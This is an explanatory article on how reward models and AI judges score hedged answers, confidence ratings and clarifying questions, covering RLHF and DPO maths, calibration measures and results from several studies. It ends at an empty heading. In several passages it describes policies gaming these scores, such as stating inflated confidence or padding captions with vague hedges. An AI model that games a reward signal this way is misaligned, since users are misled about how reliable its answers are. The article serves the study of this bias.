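# Reward model bias against expressed uncertainty and clarifying questions

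## How reward models, AI judges and expressions of doubt work

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in part to earn high scores. The score for a reply usually comes from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's choices between replies, or from an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade replies. Reward model bias against expressed uncertainty is the tendency of these scores to be lower when a reply admits doubt or asks the user what they meant, even when the doubt is warranted or the question would have led to a better answer. Training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common, so an assistant trained on scores with this bias may learn to sound sure when it is probably wrong and to guess what the user meant when it could have asked.

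### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict text. In pre-training, developers adjust it until it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. For Meta's Llama 3, this was more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A model at this stage, called a base model, can continue a text but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Llama base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush's name, then runs on into the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example requests with good replies until it reliably answers what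 people ask.

Fine-tuning shows a model good replies but not which of two passable replies people prefer, so developers also collect rankings. Zeng and colleagues describe a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A rater picks the apology, and the pair goes into a dataset with that reply marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

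A reward model condenses many thousands of such choices into a number. It is normally the fine-tuned language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single score, r. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which sets the probability that the chosen reply wins at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

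loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. As Lambert points out, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

This formula has no term for truth, so the score can reflect anything that separates preferred replies from rejected ones, including wording. Suppose that raters see many pairs that differ only in a phrase of doubt, and that they pick the reply without it 60% of the time. The loss is then smallest when σ of the score gap equals 0.6, which makes the gap log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If they pick it 75% of the time, the gap grows to about 1.1. Real replies differ in many ways at once, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference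 among raters can become a consistent deduction. This deduction, the uncertainty penalty, is the drop in score when doubt is added to an answer whose content stays the same.

In the last step the model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes replies to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the replies that scored well. Developers also charge the policy for straying, so that what it maximises is

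average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized, and therefore how strongly a given gap in scores changes the policy. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy with too much freedom finds replies that score well without being useful.

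The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later systems followed the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs to compare.

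Lambert also notes that an episode normally consists of one prompt and one reply, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. With this single-turn scoring, a reply that asks the user a question is scored before the user answers.

By 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. Leading developers put much of their effort into tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. These tasks are often scored by answer-key grading, which checks only whether a reply matches a reference answer. A single stage can also combine both methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 model with a round that used both checkable problems and preference-based reward models.

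Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the same ranked pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the frozen copy. Its loss has the same form as the one above, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of r. A DPO policy therefore contains a reward model of sorts, and researchers can calculate a score for any reply from its probabilities. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* when they tested a DPO model alongside a conventional reward model. The term "preference optimisation" covers both RLHF and DPO.

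According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO now hold the choices of a strong language model instead of a person's. A language model used this way is called an AI judge. It receives a prompt with grading instructions, the user's request and either one reply to mark or two to choose between. Developers use its verdicts both to train new models and to compare finished ones. A widely copied prompt, from the chat test MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors, and includes a warning against favouring the first answer or the longer one. It has no guidance on hedges or on questions back to the user, and a reply that consists of a question is unlikely to show much depth or detail. Some newer set-ups give the judge a rubric, a checklist for the individual prompt with a weight or priority on each item. Whether an admission of doubt gains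 or loses points then depends on who or what wrote the checklist.

### Ways of expressing doubt

Suppose someone types, "What time is the last train to Brighton?" An assistant could respond in any of these ways (the time is invented):

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The last train is at 23:32. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but I think the last train is at 23:32. |
| Strengthener | I'm certain the last train is at 23:32. |
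| Verbalised confidence | The last train is at 23:32. Confidence: 6 out of 10. |
| Abstention | I don't know. I can't see today's timetable. |
| Clarifying question | Which station are you leaving from? |

The first three terms follow Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), who use the linguists' term "weakener" for a hedge in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They found 76 different strengtheners and 105 different weakeners in nine language models' replies to exam questions, so no short list of phrases will catch them all.

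Verbalised confidence is the level of confidence a model states in its reply, as a number or a word. Leng and colleagues distinguish it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. Users normally see only the stated confidence, which can differ from those probabilities. For example, a model may give "23:32" a probability of 0.5 and still write that it is certain.

Hedges, strengtheners and confidence levels are added to an answer and can be removed without removing the answer itself. An abstention contains no answer, and a clarifying question postpones the answer until the user replies. In practice, these categories can overlap. One test item in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) begins like an abstention, with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", yet works as a hedge because it goes on to name both a television character and the actor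 who played him.

### Calibration

Doubt helps a reader only if it turns up in the right places. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right: of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps with each band weighted by its share of the answers:

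ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

For example, a model might answer ten questions, stating 90% confidence in eight answers and 60% in the other two. If six of the eight are right, accuracy is 75%, which is 15 percentage points below the stated confidence. If one of the other two is right, accuracy is 50%, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

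If the model's stated confidences had been 75% and 50% instead, the ECE would have been zero with the same seven right answers. The ECE would also have been zero if the stated confidence had been 70% all ten times, which matches the average accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A second measure, the AUROC, is therefore useful. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant 70% scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the ten answers in the example score about 0.60.

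*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether hedges predict errors in answers from models that had not been asked to state their confidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges did carry some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

### What counts as bias

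A reward model or AI judge is biased against doubt if it gives a response a lower score for expressing uncertainty or asking a clarifying question, even though the content is equally good or the response would serve the user better.

Experimenters can vary how confident a reply sounds without changing its answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. Leng and colleagues attach a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. Since the answer is identical, any difference in score must come from the expressed confidence.

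Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an unbiased scorer may let hedging change an answer's score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* sets the limit at zero, because a phrase like "I am unsure" doesn't change whether an answer is correct. Fein and colleagues allow a direct right answer to outscore a hedged right one, as long as every right answer outscores every wrong one and a hedged wrong answer outscores a direct wrong one. The first standard makes sense for a judge that only marks answers right or wrong. The second looks better as a training target, because a needless hedge makes a solid answer slightly less useful to the user. The standards agree on the most important points, that a hedged right answer should not lose to a confident wrong one and that a wrong answer should not gain points by dropping its hedge.

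Some penalties on doubt are still reasonable. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, includes a discount for systematic hedging, because a captioner could otherwise game the judge with vague phrases. Each caption gets a free allowance of uncertain phrases that grows with its length. Every hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five of them cut it to about 61% of its original value. The discount targets evasive captions, which qualify everything with "possibly" or "perhaps" and are worse because they give little definite information about the image.

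Abstentions and clarifying questions differ in content from direct answers, so they have to be compared by how well they serve the user. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a request containing the word "football", which means different games to different users. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. A low score for asking which game the user meant would be bias if asking would have led to better answers across all users. When a request has only one sensible reading, a question adds a turn without improving the answer, so a lower score is fair. Zhang and colleagues' rankings therefore break ties in favour of the direct answer. Similarly, "I don't know" serves the traveller to Brighton better than a wrong time but worse than the right one.

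Research on "reward uncertainty" is a separate field about how far off a reward model's own score might be, given that the model learned from a limited set of rankings. That score can be uncertain even when the reply contains no hedge. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of putting a confidence interval around each score. The most common is to train several reward models, or several output layers on a shared one, and measure uncertainty by the spread of their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives how much to subtract from the score when the spread is wide. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious score is μ − σ²/2β. Both literatures use the ECE, but *RewardUQ* applies it to a reward model's predictions of which reply people will prefer, not to an assistant's confidence in its answers.

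The cautious score does not correct a bias against doubt either. Reward models trained on the same rankings may all lower a hedged reply's score by the same amount, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the models in such a group can share failures. The spread between their scores is then narrow, so almost nothing is subtracted and the penalty for hedging remains.

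## How reward models score hedged answers

### Capital cities

Zhou and colleagues made an early measurement of the uncertainty penalty by testing a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant released in 2023. They used 183 question-and-answer pairs about the capitals of countries and varied the wording of the answers with 30 phrases that chatbots commonly produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86.

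Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.88-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that the plain reply would be preferred about 99.7% of the time. But the reward model also scored replies with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", below plain ones, such as "It's Nouakchott", which is the opposite of what a model that favoured certainty would do. Volunteers in a separate experiment relied on plain statements and strengtheners about equally often, so sounding surer does not explain the plain replies' higher scores.

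Zhou and colleagues give "I think it's" as an example of a reply in their test but don't make clear whether the name of a capital followed. If it didn't, the scores show how the reward model rates an opening phrase, which may differ from how it rates a complete hedged answer.

To find the source of the reward model's bias against hedging, researchers examined four datasets used to train it, which include summaries, answers to research questions and conversations with an assistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. We would expect the opposite if raters preferred certainty.

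In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, which express certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Raters may also mildly dislike any remark about how sure the writer is.

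The count of hedges in chosen and rejected texts is a weaker explanation of the reward model's scores. The two groups were equal in size, and 52.9% of the texts containing a hedge were rejected. A reward model that learned exactly this difference would deduct about 0.12 points for a hedge, but the OpenAssistant model deducted nearly 6. Some of the gap may be due to unfamiliar input, because the very short replies in the test were unlike most of the texts the model had learned from.

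Hedged texts also tend to contain worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject more hedged texts than plain ones. To test whether raters penalize hedging itself, an experimenter has to keep the answer the same and change only how confidently it is expressed.

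### The same reply with different confidence

Leng and colleagues added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of replies in RewardBench, a public set of chosen and rejected replies for testing reward models. They picked the number at random from the high or the low end of the scale. They also put an instruction before the prompt asking for a rating of the answer's accuracy or helpfulness, so that the line would make sense in context. In one item, a user asks how to detail a car, and the reply covers washing, polishing and vacuuming, then ends with "Confidence: 2".

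They then compared scores in four set-ups, or modes:

| Mode | Replies compared | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected, with no confidence line | Whether the reward model can tell better replies from worse ones |
| Chosen with confidence | Two copies of the chosen reply, one with high and one with low confidence | The effect of stated confidence on a good reply |
| Rejected with confidence | Two copies of the rejected reply, one with high and one with low confidence | The effect of stated confidence on a poor reply |
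| Confidence reversed | Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high confidence | Whether stated confidence can outweigh quality |

A reward model can reasonably give the confident copy of a chosen reply a higher score, since a good answer deserves confidence. The rejected replies are a better test of bias, because a poor answer with "Confidence: 9" misleads the reader more than the same answer with "Confidence: 2". A well-calibrated reward model would therefore favour high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones.

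The main experiment covered ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a policy trained with DPO. Both could tell chosen replies from rejected ones without a confidence line. Both also consistently scored the confident copy of a reply higher, whether the reply was chosen or rejected. In the reversed mode, rejected replies won substantially more often. A single line of made-up confidence could thus outweigh the differences in length, tone and correctness that normally decide such comparisons. Leng and colleagues published the counts only as bar charts, so the exact size of the increase is unknown.

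The DPO model's score reflects how much more probable training has made a reply. When two copies of a reply differ only in the last line, everything before that line cancels out of the comparison. A higher score for "Confidence: 9" than for "Confidence: 2" therefore means that training raised the odds of the model writing 9 rather than 2 after that reply.

Other reward models showed the same bias, though some much more than others. The bias weakened when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction about rating the answer, which suggests that it comes partly from treating the rating as evidence. Scoring a reply higher for stating high confidence makes sense if such statements have usually been informative. The inference fails in training because the policy writes its own rating and can give itself a 10 every time without penalty.

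One weakness of the design is that a rejected reply is not always wrong. It may be accurate but dull, or less complete than the chosen one, and a low confidence rating would then be inappropriate. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour particular points on a numerical scale, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in their version of the test.

For each question, researchers checked whether the reward model gave the right answer its top score, and which of the three confidence levels earned that answer the most points. The two would correlate strongly if reward models favoured high confidence only on the questions they could get right. Across five reward models, the correlations were 0.35, 0.27, 0.18, 0.07 and, for the OpenAssistant model, 0.00. Some reward models thus have a modest tendency to favour confidence where it is justified, but none comes close to doing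 so reliably.

### Right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues also tested hedges in words, using questions with known answers. This lets one say when a hedge should help. For a reward model able to answer the question, their standard is:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

No fixed deduction for hedging can satisfy this ordering. If a reward model subtracts k points from every hedged reply, a hedged wrong answer scores k points below the same answer stated directly, which breaks the last part of the ordering. The failure is worse when the right answer leads the wrong one by less than k points, because the hedged right answer then scores below the direct wrong one, and the reward model rewards the policy for being confidently wrong.

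The test used about 27,000 questions from four sources: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks) and PlausibleQA (general knowledge, with plausible wrong answers). The five reward models were the OpenAssistant model from the capital-city test and four much newer ones. One of the newer models came from the Allen Institute for AI and three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one of which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

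Reward models usually score direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the hedged version scored higher less than half the time. For the leading model, Skywork's Llama 8B, it scored higher 0.7% of the time on mathematics and 2.4% on MMLU.

Hedging also cost right answers their lead. The share of questions on which the right answer outscored the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not. The per-model results, with the lowest and highest figures across the four question sets, were:

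| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7–38.9% | 32.0–46.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8–10.3% | 24.4–31.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 3.3–23.9% | 46.7–62.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 5.6–62.6% | 35.1–77.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.7–10.0% | 26.5–66.8% |

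The fall in accuracy is roughly the share of questions on which the right answer had outscored the wrong one by less than the penalty for hedging. It therefore depends on how well a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones and how heavily it penalizes hedging. The two Qwen models came from the same training process but differ in size, and the smaller one lost more accuracy, as one would expect if its right answers led by smaller margins. The losses therefore occur mainly on questions where the two scores are close, which are likely to include hard questions on which a policy has good reason to hedge.

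The OpenAssistant model had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss does not show that it tolerates hedging. In a separate test on school mathematics, it picked the right answer over the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It still scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones in 61% to 73% of cases. That tendency is much weaker than the 5.88-point gap on the capital-city questions would imply, so the gap was probably specific to those phrases and questions. The newer models picked right answers far more often and, in most comparisons, penalized hedging more consistently.

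The most striking errors were in mathematics, where all five reward models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged right one on more than half of the questions. The rate ranged from 52.9% for Skywork's Qwen 8B to 74.6% for the smaller Qwen model.

Fein and colleagues also checked whether the penalty for hedging depended on the reward model's ability to answer the question. They split the questions by whether the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, then compared direct and hedged copies of the right answer in each group. The ranking made little difference for Skywork's Llama 8B. It scored the direct copy higher 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set, where it had ranked the answers correctly, and 87% to 100% of the time where it had ranked them wrongly.

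The AllenAI model's results on PlausibleQA were the exception. It scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time. It scored the direct copy of a right answer higher in 84.6% of the cases it had ranked correctly, but in only 23.5% of those it had ranked wrongly. This is close to how a reward model should behave, and it came from standard training with no special treatment of hedges. On mathematics, however, the same model scored the direct copy higher more than 99% of the time in both groups, so a reward model's treatment of hedging can apparently depend on the kind of question.

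### How far the tests reach

Hedging also makes an answer longer. In Fein and colleagues' test, adding a hedge increased the number of words before the answer from three to ten. They did not test a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty) of similar length, so their results cannot show how much of the penalty is for doubt and how much is for adding any words at all. The capital-city scores suggest that this distinction matters. Hedges lowered those scores by 5.88 points and strengtheners lowered them by 3.21, so more than half of the drop occurred even when the added phrase expressed certainty.

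Length may also contribute. In another of their tests, all four newer reward models became less accurate when the right answer was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the average right answer grew from 171 words to 477. Seven extra words are a much smaller change, but they are a large part of a one-line reply. Leng and colleagues' test avoids this problem because both copies of a reply carry a confidence line and differ only in the number, and it still found the bias against doubt. It is unclear how large the bias would be in the other two tests after subtracting the effect of the extra words.

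The three tests used only generic hedges. A reader who sees "I'm not entirely sure" at the start of an answer learns that something may be wrong, but not what. A good human expert would more often say which part is doubtful and why, for instance that the year is certain but two records disagree about the month. A reward model might score this more informative kind of hedge quite differently. There is some evidence, though, that the stock phrase represents a wider category, since a correction that Fein and colleagues built from it also shifted their models' choices among ordinary benchmark replies towards ones that express more uncertainty.

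Hedges may also be least useful on the questions that are easiest to test. A school mathematics problem has one answer, and hedging a correct answer makes the reader do unnecessary checking. In forecasts, medical advice and questions on which experts disagree, the doubt is part of the answer. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with checkable answers. RewardBench includes everyday requests such as the one about the car, so the bias probably extends beyond exam questions, but a number at the end of a reply is very different from a doctor's explanation of what the symptoms leave uncertain.

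A more basic objection is that a reward model receives only the text, while whether a hedge was honest depends on how sure the policy was. If a policy guesses, hedges, and happens to be right, its hedge was warranted, yet the ordering above allows the reward model to penalize it.

Over many replies this need not discourage honest hedging. Let a be the points that a hedge loses on a right answer, b the points that it gains on a wrong one, and p the policy's chance of being right. On average, a hedge changes the score by

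(1 − p) · b − p · a

This is positive whenever p is less than b/(a + b). For example, if a is 1 and b is 3, hedging raises the average score when the chance of being right is below 75%. This requires b to be greater than zero and the reward model to recognise wrong answers, but the reward model doesn't need access to the policy's confidence.

Fein and colleagues found that hedged wrong answers mostly scored below direct ones, so b was usually negative. Both terms then count against the hedge, and hedging lowers the average score however unsure the policy is. Their percentages show how often hedging lowered the score but not by how much, which would also affect how strongly a policy responds. They did not train any policies on these scores.

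All the reward models named so far are public and have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the tests do not directly measure the private reward models that companies use for their commercial assistants. The private models may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the comparison between the OpenAssistant model and its successors gives little reason to expect greater accuracy alone to remove the penalty.

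### Vague answers and numerical ranges

Some reward models give high scores to replies that commit to very little, which seems at first to conflict with a penalty on doubt. The evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which tested five features of language-model prose, including vagueness. The paper defines vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A specific reply to a question about the benefits of exercise might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The paper's vague version is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

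The vagueness test used 100 questions, most of them written by people asking about research on language technology. For each question, a language model rewrote a reply to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. The test compared these two rewrites, which reduces the chance that a side effect of rewriting decided the outcome. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view was the standard.

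Four reward models disagreed with that standard on more than half of the pairs, which is more often than random choice would have. They picked the vague reply much more often than people did, and three AI judges showed the same tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data.

A reward model can favour vague replies and still penalise explicit doubt, because vagueness reduces how much a reply claims, while a hedge reduces how sure it sounds about a claim. The sentence about exercise contains no hedge. It makes four plain statements, each so broad that it could hardly be wrong.

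If the same reward model has both tendencies, a policy with low confidence in a fact could lose points for stating it with a hedge and might gain some for giving a generality instead. The user would then get a less informative answer with no sign of the uncertainty. This is a conjecture, because Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. tested different reward models and neither measured both tendencies together.

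The same experiments help explain how a small tilt in the training data could accompany a large penalty in the OpenAssistant model. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind their four reward models. When only one reply in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon so much more than people did that they disagreed with the majority on over half of the jargon pairs. In the rewritten pairs, the five features studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Reward models can evidently turn a slight pattern in the rankings into a strong preference, though hedges were not among the features in this study.

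A numerical range can also express uncertainty. An estimate that a bridge will cost between £40 million and £50 million leaves the exact figure open but still gives the reader definite information. A reward model could score such a range highly for its detail and still penalise "I'm not sure". None of the three tests rules this out, because they compared only stock phrases and confidence ratings.

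*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could look for such distinctions without an experimenter having to think of them first. A language model is trained to propose which behaviours made one reply score higher than another. An editing step then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Even in the best case, only 48% of proposals passed both checks, so a plausible explanation of why a reward model gave a higher score to a numerical range would need to pass them before anyone relied on it.

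Expressing doubt as an exact number does not always prevent a lower score. In Leng and colleagues' comparisons, "Confidence: 2" consistently scored lower than "Confidence: 9", though both are equally exact.

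## How AI judges and answer keys grade hedges and "I don't know"

A developer can instruct an AI judge to ignore how sure an answer sounds and check only whether it is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, by Lee and colleagues, used a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges can do this.

### Marking one answer against a reference

The larger part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, 1,000 from GPT-4 and 1,000 from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People had already marked every answer right or wrong. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o add a hedge to one copy of each answer and a strengthener to another, then checked the results by hand. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one copy, and must reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the copy is correct.

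EMBER measures the change in a judge's accuracy, which is its rate of agreement with the human marks on altered answers minus its rate on plain ones. It also measures the verdict switch rate, which is the share of answers on which the alteration changed the verdict in either direction. When GPT-4o marked GPT-4's right answers, for example, hedging turned 19.4% of its verdicts from correct to incorrect and 0.4% from incorrect to correct. The switch rate was therefore 19.8%, while accuracy fell by 19.0 points, from 92.7% to 73.7%.

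Here is the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked as correct:

| AI judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

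All five judges accepted fewer answers, right or wrong, once hedges were added. With GPT-4o as the grader, a hedge lowered the chance of a pass by 19.0 percentage points for right answers and 6.5 for wrong ones, so hedging never helped, as with most of the reward models.

The paper's main results almost certainly swap GPT-4-turbo's columns for right and wrong answers, and the table above corrects this. As published, they show the judge's accuracy on right answers rising by 2 points with a hedge, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the one judge that departed from the trend. But in their breakdown by question set, hedging lowers its accuracy on right answers from 84.5% to 81.0% in one set and from 98.0% to 95.1% in the other. On average, it falls from 91.7% to 88.5%, and those two averages appear in the main results under wrong answers. With the columns corrected, GPT-4-turbo shows a mild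 form of the bias.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that more capable judges are more robust holds for the two Llama models. But GPT-4o, the newest of the OpenAI judges, lost about six times as much accuracy on hedged right answers as GPT-4-turbo did. GPT-4o's loss also varied with whose answers it marked, and was only 6.6 points on hedged right answers from the Bing chatbot.

The copies with strengtheners help separate the penalty for doubt from any penalty for extra words, which the hedge test on reward models could not do. "I am certain that" is about as long as "I'm not sure, but", yet strengtheners lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in judging GPT-4's right answers by 1.5 points, while hedges lowered it by 19.0. Llama-3-8B lost 4.9 points with strengtheners and 47.2 with hedges, so both judges were clearly reacting to the doubt. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 4.7 points with strengtheners and 5.2 with hedges,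 so almost any added phrase would probably have lowered its accuracy by a similar amount.

Some of EMBER's hedges are odd, however. The benchmark draws on the 20 hedges that language models produced most often in the study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in proportion to their frequency. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" accounts for 10.3% of them, "seems unlikely" for 6.7% and "I don't know" for 4.4%. A judge could reasonably record that the model didn't know when an answer follows "I don't know", and "seems unlikely" can sound like a denial of the answer it is attached to. These three phrases make up more than a fifth of the hedges and could explain a good part of GPT-4o's loss, though Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points with the same phrases.

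### Choosing between two answers

The other part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Each response comes in plain, hedged and strengthened versions, which makes nine possible pairs per instruction. In one pair, the instruction asks for the first prime number above 50. The correct response gives 53 but opens with "I'm not sure", and the incorrect one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". The judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

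When both responses were stated plainly, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time. When only the correct response had a hedge, its accuracy fell to 88.3%. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, and that of Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it picked the wrong response more often than the hedged correct one.

When both responses had hedges, accuracy barely changed. Llama-3-8B scored 78.9%, compared with 77.0% on plain pairs, although 22.1% of its verdicts switched. The switches went both ways and mostly cancelled out, which is why EMBER also measures the share of verdicts that switch. A hedge therefore hurts a response most when the competing response has none. A developer whose model hedges honestly would be at a disadvantage against developers whose models don't, but the disadvantage would be much smaller if all the models hedged.

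GPT-4o did far better at choosing between two responses than at marking single answers. Perhaps having to choose makes a judge focus on the difference between the responses, which in these pairs is a factual error. When marking a single response, a judge can treat the hedge as a failure to answer and output "No".

Most real comparisons do not have one right and one wrong answer. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared a stronger GPT model with a weaker one (they name GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) on instructions where both, one or neither might be correct. Llama-3-70B judged the answers. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but 22.8% after they added hedges to its answers.

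Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 58.6% corresponds to a lead of 0.35 points and a win rate of 22.8% to a deficit of 1.22. The hedges therefore lowered the stronger model's score by about 1.57 points, more than four times its original lead. The experiment is harsher than real use, because a well-calibrated model would hedge only the answers it doubted. A model that hedged everything would deserve to lose some comparisons, but hardly more than three-quarters of them to a weaker model.

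Changing the judge's prompt had mixed results. Lee and colleagues tried adding a sentence warning Llama-3-70B that such markers "may be deceiving", and separately had the judge reason step by step before its verdict. They report that both methods improved robustness, and in the paired test the loss from hedging the correct response did shrink, from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and to 7.7 with reasoning. But when the judge marked GPT-4's right answers one at a time, the loss grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and to 13.6 with reasoning. Reasoning step by step may have led the judge to discuss the hedge more.

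### People doing the same job

People are much less affected when they mark answers against a reference. Lee and colleagues had nine people each mark 100 of the question-answering items. Three marked the plain versions, three the strengthened ones and three the hedged ones, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. With 300 verdicts per version, the plain and hedged results differ by one verdict.

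GPT-4o's accuracy, calculated like the human figures across right and wrong answers from both chatbots, falls from about 90% to 80% when the answers are hedged. A test with 100 items would probably detect a drop that large, but it could easily miss a human bias of a few points. The three people who marked hedged answers also agreed with one another slightly less than the other groups did.

This is compatible with the human preference data, in which raters chose hedged texts less often than plain ones, because the tasks were different. The raters chose the reply they liked better, while the nine graders checked whether an answer matched a reference. Someone can like "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" less than a plain answer and still mark it correct. People appear to keep the two judgments separate, but for several of the AI judges, preference affected grading. Developers train language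 models partly on human preferences, so the AI judges may have learned the preference for plain answers that way, though EMBER doesn't test this explanation.

The human comparison covers only the task with a reference answer. Lee and colleagues left out the paired instructions because people's own knowledge would have affected their choices, so it is unknown whether people would also have picked 53 over a confident 51.

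### Judges from 2025 and 2026

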